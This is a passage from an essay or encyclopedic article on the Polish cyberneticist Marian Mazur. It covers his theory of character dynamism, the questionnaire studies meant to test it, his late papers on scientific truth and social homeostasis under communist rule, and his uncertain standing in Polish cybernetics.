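The drift does conflict with the formulas, in which C and A are constants and C / A therefore stays the same from birth to death. One repair would be to use the ratio of the body's current growth rate, relative to its size, to its current rate of ageing. In the example above, this ratio would be nearly 6 at age 10, exactly 1 at 24, when power peaks, and below 0.1 at 50. It drifts as Mazur described, but in later life it reverses his original definition, because doubling C would make the same person more endodynamic at 50.

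Surroundings can also affect growth and ageing without doing damage. Better-fed children grow faster and reach puberty earlier, and treatment for high blood pressure slows the wear on arteries. If dynamism depends on growth and ageing, food and medicine can change it, so it is not rigid by Mazur's own definition.

According to Biernacka and colleagues, Mazur thought surroundings could influence a related property, the width of character. People with a narrow character keep mostly to the behaviour of one class, while people with a wide character show the behaviour of several. Width helps to explain how a spendthrift can learn to keep a budget. But if experience can widen a character, training may sometimes work as well as a change of situation.

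### Attempts to test the theory

The published tests on people measure their answers to questions or other people's opinions of them, not C and A. The recent studies cite no psychologist's review of the 1976 book. The closest thing to one is a 2010 chapter in which the psychologist M. Starzomska modelled the stages of anorexia as those of an autonomous system. According to Biernacka and colleagues, she found that the theory helped her state possible mechanisms and pointed to a way of breaking the patient's vicious circle that therapists already use. She also found serious limitations and asked for more research before anyone tried new applications.

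Biernacka's team wrote a questionnaire in three parts. The first has 35 items, each with five answers, one for each class. On money, for example, the answers run from letting it slip through one's fingers to preferring to buy nothing. The second measures dynamism from 0 to 90 by asking how often respondents do or feel certain things, such as creating something or finding that time drags. The third asks how far respondents agree with nine statements, including "I am wasteful".

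In a pilot with about 55 people, those with higher dynamism gave more exodynamic answers (a correlation of 0.61) and fewer endostatic ones (−0.63). The team took this as support for Mazur. But the questions in all three parts come from his descriptions, so the correlations mainly show that people answer similar questions in similar ways. This is still useful, since the traits in his portraits might have been unrelated, but it provides no evidence about growth or ageing.

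Some of the results fit the theory poorly. Endodynamic answers, which should fall most steeply as dynamism rises, are missing from the significant correlations with the dynamism scale. In one cluster of 14 people, answers from both extremes were more common than in any other cluster, but the theory describes a person's dynamism with a single number, which cannot be strongly positive and strongly negative at once. Biernacka and colleagues suggest that these people balance exodynamic traits with endodynamic ones, and they see no conflict with the theory. It is hard to see which answers would count against a one-dimensional scale if this mixture does not.

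A later preprint, *Character Dynamism Questionnaire*, reports a larger study with 211 participants. Most scales were reliable, meaning that people answered the items on each scale consistently. The endodynamic scale was less so, with a reliability of 0.56, where researchers usually want at least 0.7. The results on age were inconsistent, so they don't clearly support the lifelong drift in character that Mazur described. In the pilot, age had also correlated only with endodynamic answers, and weakly (0.29).

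The preprint gives better support to Mazur's claim that psychology and physiology had no term even roughly equivalent to dynamism. Of the participants, 111 also completed a questionnaire based on the work of Jan Strelau, a Polish psychologist who explained temperament by how the nervous system regulates stimulation. Dynamism overlapped with temperament only partly, and at most moderately. It therefore seems to include something that Strelau's scales do not measure, though it might still overlap with traits such as thrift or extraversion.

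In 2024, Ziębacz compared how pupils at a residential youth centre in the Opole region described themselves with how their educators described them. The 40 participants included ten educators. Endostatic answers made up 46 per cent of one pupil's self-description but only 15 per cent of the educator's description of the same pupil. For another pupil, the exostatic share was 26 per cent in the self-description and 64 per cent in the educator's. Ziębacz concludes that a profile across all five classes is more useful than a single label. It is unclear whose profile a teacher should use when the two disagree.

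Her further analysis relies on Shannon's entropy, which she treats as a measure of how unpredictable a pupil's behaviour is, but entropy calculated from these answers shows only how evenly they are spread over the classes. Some of the figures are also impossible. The total entropy for five classes cannot exceed 2.32 bits, but she reports 5.57 for one class alone.

Ziębacz also describes a 1987 experiment by Lechowska and Mazur's biographer Lechowski at a railway technical school in Warsaw. Pupils whose diploma projects suited their dynamism were more engaged and got better results. This is the most direct test of Mazur's advice to change the situation. But many teachers would expect pupils to work harder on projects that suit them, whatever theory the match was based on. A stronger test would compare matching projects to pupils by Mazur's dynamism classes with asking pupils what they would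 like to do.

### Defenders, sceptics and Shakespeare

Pawlak (2020), in *The forgotten Genius. Prof. Marian Mazur and the Polish School of Cybernetics*, makes claims that go well beyond this evidence. He writes that someone who knows the rules of each character can predict a person's actions "in every situation" and find the field in which that person is most likely to succeed. He concludes that the theory has wide uses in education, psychology and management, including human resources. An employer who trusted the weak endodynamic scale could reject applicants for a character they do not have.

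In *Sześćdziesiąt lat cybernetyki i polskiej informatyki*, Sienkiewicz and Nowak describe how a fashion for economic, medical, pedagogical and other cybernetics spread in the 1960s. They write that people often applied its concepts and simple models uncritically to the traditional problems of single disciplines, with especially glaring examples in the humanities and social sciences. They do not name Mazur. They write as admirers of cybernetics and credit it with spreading a rational way of thinking about society and the economy in Poland.

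Their complaint fits Mazur only in part. He defined his terms and set out his derivation, so readers can find the step where it fails. But he applied a simple model of mass and wear to questions of thrift, rules and charm without checking whether it fit real people, and Pawlak later extended it to decisions about staff.

In *Dynamism of Character in Shakespeare's Mature Tragedies* (2003), the literary scholar Piotr Sadowski applied Mazur's concept to figures in the plays, a use that does not require measuring anyone. The theory suits tragedy because it separates character from situation. Critics have long remarked that Othello in Hamlet's place would have killed Claudius at once, while Hamlet in Othello's place would have seen through Iago. Each man meets the situation that his character is least able to handle, and neither can change his character in time. King Lear is harder to explain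 this way. He begins by giving away a kingdom for flattery and ends wanting only to share a prison with his daughter Cordelia, a change much too quick for ageing to explain. A critic who follows Mazur has to attribute it to Lear's new situation or to the damage from his madness.

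## Last papers, teaching and standing in Polish science

Mazur explained cybernetics mostly to people outside the field. Górny's history of cybernetics in Polish law, *Cybernetyczne spojrzenie na prawo* (2017), cites a 1963 article on the human life course, with a note that Mazur had recently given a series of talks on the subject. The article appeared in a journal for measurement and control engineers. Later that year, he wrote in an electrical engineering journal that anyone who asks whether machines can think should first ask what thinking is.

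Górny is a follower of Mazur, so his praise should carry less weight, but he gives exact references. He doesn't mention Mazur teaching a regular university course in cybernetics. Mazur did serve as an additional reviewer of a thesis on a cybernetic model of law, which Andrzej Kisza, a practising advocate, submitted for habilitation (the qualification above a doctorate). Kisza argued that rules meant to remove confusion from the law create new confusion, which then requires more rules.

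In 1970 Mazur also published *Historia naturalna polskiego naukowca* ("A Natural History of the Polish Scholar"), a satire on academic life. He wanted to rid science of most of its bureaucracy, and according to Górny the book made him many enemies. He was still able to publish, and in 1980 his article on the social importance of cybernetics appeared in *Nowe Drogi*, the ruling party's theoretical monthly. He complained in the article that almost everyone with a secondary education had heard of cybernetics but very few could say what it was.

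### A book for a passport

*Cybernetyka a zarządzanie* ("Cybernetics and Management", 1969) had a much smaller audience. The Interior Ministry, which ran both the police and the secret police, issued it for internal use. Górny reports that Mazur had to write it to get a passport. He gives no source, but the claim is plausible because Poles did not normally keep passports at home and the same ministry decided who could travel.

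The book contains few examples from the ministry's work. More than 70 pages deal with how people make decisions, and Mirosław Owoc, a forensic scientist in Poznań, later praised their breadth. Mazur also compared cyberneticists to mathematicians, who work with abstract concepts and formal operations. In his view, cyberneticists use the real world to illustrate their results, not to prove them, and so gain complete knowledge of what is possible.

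Mazur had already given arithmetic as his model in 1966. People noticed that one stone and one stone make two stones, and that the same is true of camels. They concluded that 1 + 1 = 2 and no longer needed stones or camels to check it. But one drop of water added to another can make a single drop. Arithmetic is still correct, but someone has to observe the drops to find out whether it applies to them. Similarly, a formula for autonomous systems can follow from its definitions and still not fit people. Mazur's view of proof helps to explain why he published his theory of character without testing it on anyone.

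According to accounts of his life, Mazur also advised on artificial intelligence at Rice University in Houston in 1977. The claim goes back to Lechowski's 1987 biography. It is possible, since Mazur had written about thinking machines and had evidently wanted to travel. But the usual version includes no host, project or length of stay, and Rice had no separate computer science department until 1984. The claim is little evidence of his standing abroad, because "advised" could mean a contract or a single conversation.

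### Truth in science

Mazur returned to the subject of proof in "Zagadnienie prawdy w nauce" ("The Problem of Truth in Science", 1981), published in a journal of PAX, a lay Catholic association that cooperated with the communist government. He distinguished science, philosophy and art by whether people offer their statements as true and whether they back them with proof.

In art, a playwright can have a jealous husband kill his wife without asking the audience to believe that it happened. In philosophy, a writer can claim that all jealousy is really love of oneself without proving it. In science, a researcher who claims that jealous people sleep badly has to show the evidence.

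Mazur had argued in 1970 that a person who offers a statement as true does not guarantee that it is. Courts threatened witnesses with a penalty for "false" testimony, and he thought they should say "lying" testimony, because an honest witness can also be wrong.

The test is useful for sorting statements but rather too strict for science. When Alfred Wegener argued in 1912 that the continents move, he had good evidence but nothing close to proof, and most geologists accepted the idea only in the 1960s. It would be odd to call the idea philosophy until then. Mazur could answer that Wegener should have presented it as a hypothesis and not as a truth, but then much of science would consist of statements that nobody presents as quite true.

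A bigger difficulty is what counts as proof. If deriving claims from definitions is enough, Mazur's theory of character passes his own test, but so would any other consistent theory, including one that contradicts his. If claims about people also need evidence from people, much of what he wrote about thrift and charm was philosophy by that test.

In the same paper he answered critics who feared that cybernetics would help rulers to control their subjects. He replied that these critics treated rulers like children who immediately use whatever science makes possible, and then blamed science for that use. This is a strange reassurance from someone who had written a handbook on control for the Interior Ministry, and it is hard to reconcile with his next paper.

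### The ruling clique

"Homeostaza społeczna" ("Social Homeostasis") came out in 1983, the year Mazur died. Social homeostasis is the tendency of a society, or of a group within it, to preserve its own balance. Wiener thought the law was one of the things that prevent social homeostasis in large communities, because antisocial people can use libel suits to escape public condemnation. Górny objects that the law can also help maintain it. A swindler whom everyone would recognize in a village can hide among strangers in a city, where it takes police and courts to stop him.

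Mazur's scheme allows both possibilities because it treats the interests of society, of a group and of the law as separate. These interests can agree or conflict in exactly five ways, from the rule of law to anarchy.

| Interests that agree | Interests that conflict | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Society, group and law | None | Under the rule of law, a bakery earns its living by selling safe bread |
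| Society and law | The group opposes both | A gang robs lorries |
| Society and group | The law opposes both | Farmers feed a hungry town by selling meat that they may not sell |
| Group and law | Society opposes both | A ruling clique writes privileges for itself into the law |
| None | All three oppose one another | Under anarchy, looters empty the shops while officials enforce rules that help nobody |

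Members of the ruling clique can gain at everyone else's expense without breaking the law, so the police have no reason to act. For example, the rules might let senior officials use special coupons to buy new cars at the official price, while other people wait for years or pay far more at a weekend car market.

Society can correct the gang's behaviour because people complain and the police and courts act against it. With the clique, the police and courts act against the people who complain, so a man who prints a leaflet about the coupons may end up in court. The law then protects the group's balance against disturbances from society. If the clique also censors complaints, it loses information about how angry people are, and the disturbance can grow until the first visible sign is a strike.

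Whenever Mazur wrote the paper, a reader in 1983 would not have needed the name of a country to recognise a group that could fit the law to its needs. The Polish parliament had written the party's leading role into the constitution in 1976, and party committees controlled appointments to important posts. The strikes of August 1980 produced Solidarity, a trade union independent of the party, with nearly ten million members. On 13 December 1981 the authorities imposed martial law, using decrees that the Council of State had no power to issue while parliament was in session. Parliament approved them about six weeks later.

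Official doctrine already taught that law served the ruling class in capitalist countries, but applying this to Poland was risky. In 1965 two young Warsaw academics, Jacek Kuroń and Karol Modzelewski, had gone to prison for an open letter that described the party bureaucracy as a ruling class. Mazur's abstract language let him describe the same kind of arrangement as one of five logical possibilities.

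But the scheme doesn't show how to determine what society's interest is. The party claimed to represent that interest, so one of its officials could have accepted Mazur's logic and still put People's Poland in the first row. The scheme also treats society as having a single interest, though a rise in food prices may help farmers and hurt miners. It works best when nearly everyone outside the group has the same grievance, as in the example of the cars.

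Mazur also left a theory of "complete optimisation" unfinished. Optimising usually means finding the best way to reach a given goal, such as using the least fuel per tonne of steel. The title suggests that he wanted to include more in the calculation, which would fit his old complaint about specialists, but the theory can't be assessed without a finished text.

### The official field

Polish cybernetics had its own institutions by then, but Mazur was not at the centre of them. The Polish Cybernetic Society began on 21 May 1962. According to Bielecki's dictionary entry *Cybernetyka*, the logician Henryk Greniewski initiated it. Its first president was Oskar Lange, an internationally known economist who held high state office. The Society sponsored a series of books on information and control, which included PWN's Polish edition of Wiener's *Cybernetics*. In 1968 the Military University of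 Technology opened the country's first faculty of cybernetics.

The Polish Academy of Sciences' main centre in the early 1970s was the Institute of Applied Cybernetics. It became the Institute of Organisation and Management, and in 1976 the Systems Research Institute, which Roman Kulikowski led for many years. The new names followed a change in interests. Sienkiewicz and Nowak write that disputes over whether cybernetics was a science gave way to practical decisions about which research to support. Mathematics, control theory, systems analysis and computing were given priority.

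Kulikowski and five others set out this view on 30 May 1972, in a report to the Academy's general assembly on the role of cybernetics in the country's development. His co-authors were Władysław Findeisen, Maciej Nałęcz, Jerzy Seidler, Andrzej Straszak and Stefan Węgrzyn (not the Węgrzyn who later modelled autonomous systems). Mazur was not a co-author, although he had published two theoretical books in the previous six years.

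His absence alone does not prove that anyone excluded him. Greniewski, who had started the Society, was not among the six authors either. The six were mainly specialists in control, computing and biomedical engineering, and they wrote about research priorities in those fields. Mazur's general theory of living things and information would have been hard to turn into a budget for an institute. His satire may also have offended some of the six, but Górny does not name his enemies.

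When a control engineer submitted a habilitation thesis on large systems in 1968, the reviewers were Findeisen, Kulikowski and Henryk Górecki, all leading control theorists. Mazur, by contrast, was the extra reviewer for an advocate's thesis on law. People evidently valued his judgement, but on topics at the edge of the field.

The Society's journal, *Postępy Cybernetyki* ("Advances in Cybernetics"), did cover Mazur's work. In 1980 it published an article in which Janusz Korwin-Mikke, later a well-known right-wing politician, disputed some of his claims. Górny dismisses the criticism because Korwin-Mikke used "homeostat" for a whole system that keeps its balance, while Mazur meant one part of it. But Korwin-Mikke's usage was closer to that of Ashby, who had coined the word for a whole machine. Górny does not mention Mazur holding any office in the Society or on the journal.

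Mazur died in Warsaw on 21 January 1983, aged 73, and is buried in the city's Northern Communal Cemetery. Neither Górny nor Bielecki mentions an obituary, a state decoration or membership of the Academy, and Górny would have had every reason to. Mazur probably never belonged to the Academy. The clearest posthumous honour from an institution is Lechowski's biography, which filled 14 pages of the Society's journal four years after his death. Mazur's professorship and international committee work had come from his career in electric heating. Bielecki writes that Lange was the only first-generation Polish cyberneticist whose work was widely known in the West.

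### Was there a Polish school?

Górny writes that Mazur created the "Polish school of cybernetics", with its own terms and methods, and Budajczak also calls him its founder. Bielecki uses the same phrase for a much larger group that includes Greniewski, Lange, the novelist Stanisław Lem, several brain researchers and the computer scientist Zdzisław Pawlak, with Mazur as one of many members. He also includes the psychiatrist Antoni Kępiński, who did not regard his own theory as cybernetics. The school certainly existed in this broader sense, but Mazur did not found it, since Greniewski was working on Poland's first computers in 1948, when Mazur had published nothing on cybernetics.

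In the narrower sense, the school depends heavily on Józef Kossecki, whom Górny calls Mazur's most outstanding pupil. Mazur's qualitative theory of information treated informing as a physical process, and Kossecki generalised it to include more abstract relations. He also arranged the norms that guide people on a scale from mostly informational to mostly energetic. For example, a shopkeeper may refuse to cheat because it is wrong or because an inspector may fine him. The second motive has more to do with force, so Kossecki placed legal norms nearer the energetic end than ethical norms. He argued that where respect for law is weak, as he thought it was in Poland, forcing more laws on people weakens their ethical motives too. He thought governments should bring the law closer to ethics instead.

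His students were often policemen. From 1986 to 1988 he was head of training for the Warsaw branch of ORMO, a volunteer police reserve, and his training there combined prewar police guidelines with Mazur's cybernetics. In 1989–90 he taught social cybernetics and statistics at an Interior Ministry college in Legionowo, near Warsaw. He also planned a course on organised crime, but according to Górny the minister cancelled it on the grounds that Poland had none. In 2001 he published a handbook in Kielce on "controlling people" for police officers, many of whom were writing master's theses under him. He was still giving open lectures in Warsaw in 2010.

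Kossecki's politics can't have helped the school's reputation. He helped found a secret anti-communist organisation, went to prison, and later joined the communist party. He then handled propaganda for Grunwald, a nationalist association, and after 1989 led the fringe Party X.

The school was also small. In his 1980 article, Korwin-Mikke warned that social cybernetics might lack criticism from within because so few people worked in it. The circle of followers outlived Mazur, but it had no institute and few critics who knew the theory well.

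### Who cites him now

Lawyers and forensic scientists have been unusually loyal readers of Mazur. Owoc used the qualitative theory of information in a 1973 thesis on colour photography as evidence, and presented it alongside Shannon's theory in a 1976 textbook. He also taught Mazur's ideas on character in his lectures, where Górny first heard of Mazur. In 2013 the journal of Poland's Internal Security Agency published an article that used the theory of autonomous systems to identify likely leaders of criminal groups. Another legal scholar, Maciej Kłodawski, regretted in 2012 that so few people knew the qualitative theory of information, but did not quote its definition of information.

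Górny criticizes some of these uses. Stanisław Mikke, the editor of the Polish bar's journal, suggested in 2005 that judges take a short test of dynamism that would consider their clothes. Górny points out that candidates for judge all dress formally. Since Mazur thought that dynamism falls with age, some judges would also have to leave the job just because they had aged. Górny concedes that legal cybernetics never became a lasting movement in Poland.

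Mazur's circle of admirers is still small. Górny gave the opening talk at a cybernetics conference at Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań, on whether Mazur was the ideal scholar. Lechowski, Maciej Węgrzyn and Krzysztof Zaborek (a co-author of the character questionnaire) also spoke. So did Sienkiewicz, although he and Nowak passed over Mazur in their history of Polish cybernetics.

Bielecki, who gives the most useful recent recognition from outside that circle, credits Mazur with an original theory of autonomous systems and cites the 1966 book for their general structure. But he notes that cybernetics no longer appears in Poland's official list of scientific disciplines. Much of its subject matter has moved to computing, robotics and automatic control, where researchers have little need for Mazur's terms.

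The Academy's mining committee kept the word "cybernetics" longer than most. Its Section of Cybernetics in Mining, founded in June 1969, dealt with automation, telephones and safety systems in mines, and its members discussed changing the name several times. The section ended in January 2016, after its conferences had produced almost 1,200 papers. In *Section of Cybernetics in Mining of Mining Committee*, a history of the section, Wojaczek and Miśkiewicz (2017) link the beginning of cybernetics in Poland with Mazur, among others. The only work of his that they cite is *Cybernetyka i charakter*, which came out in 1976, seven years after the section was founded, and they name the wrong publisher.
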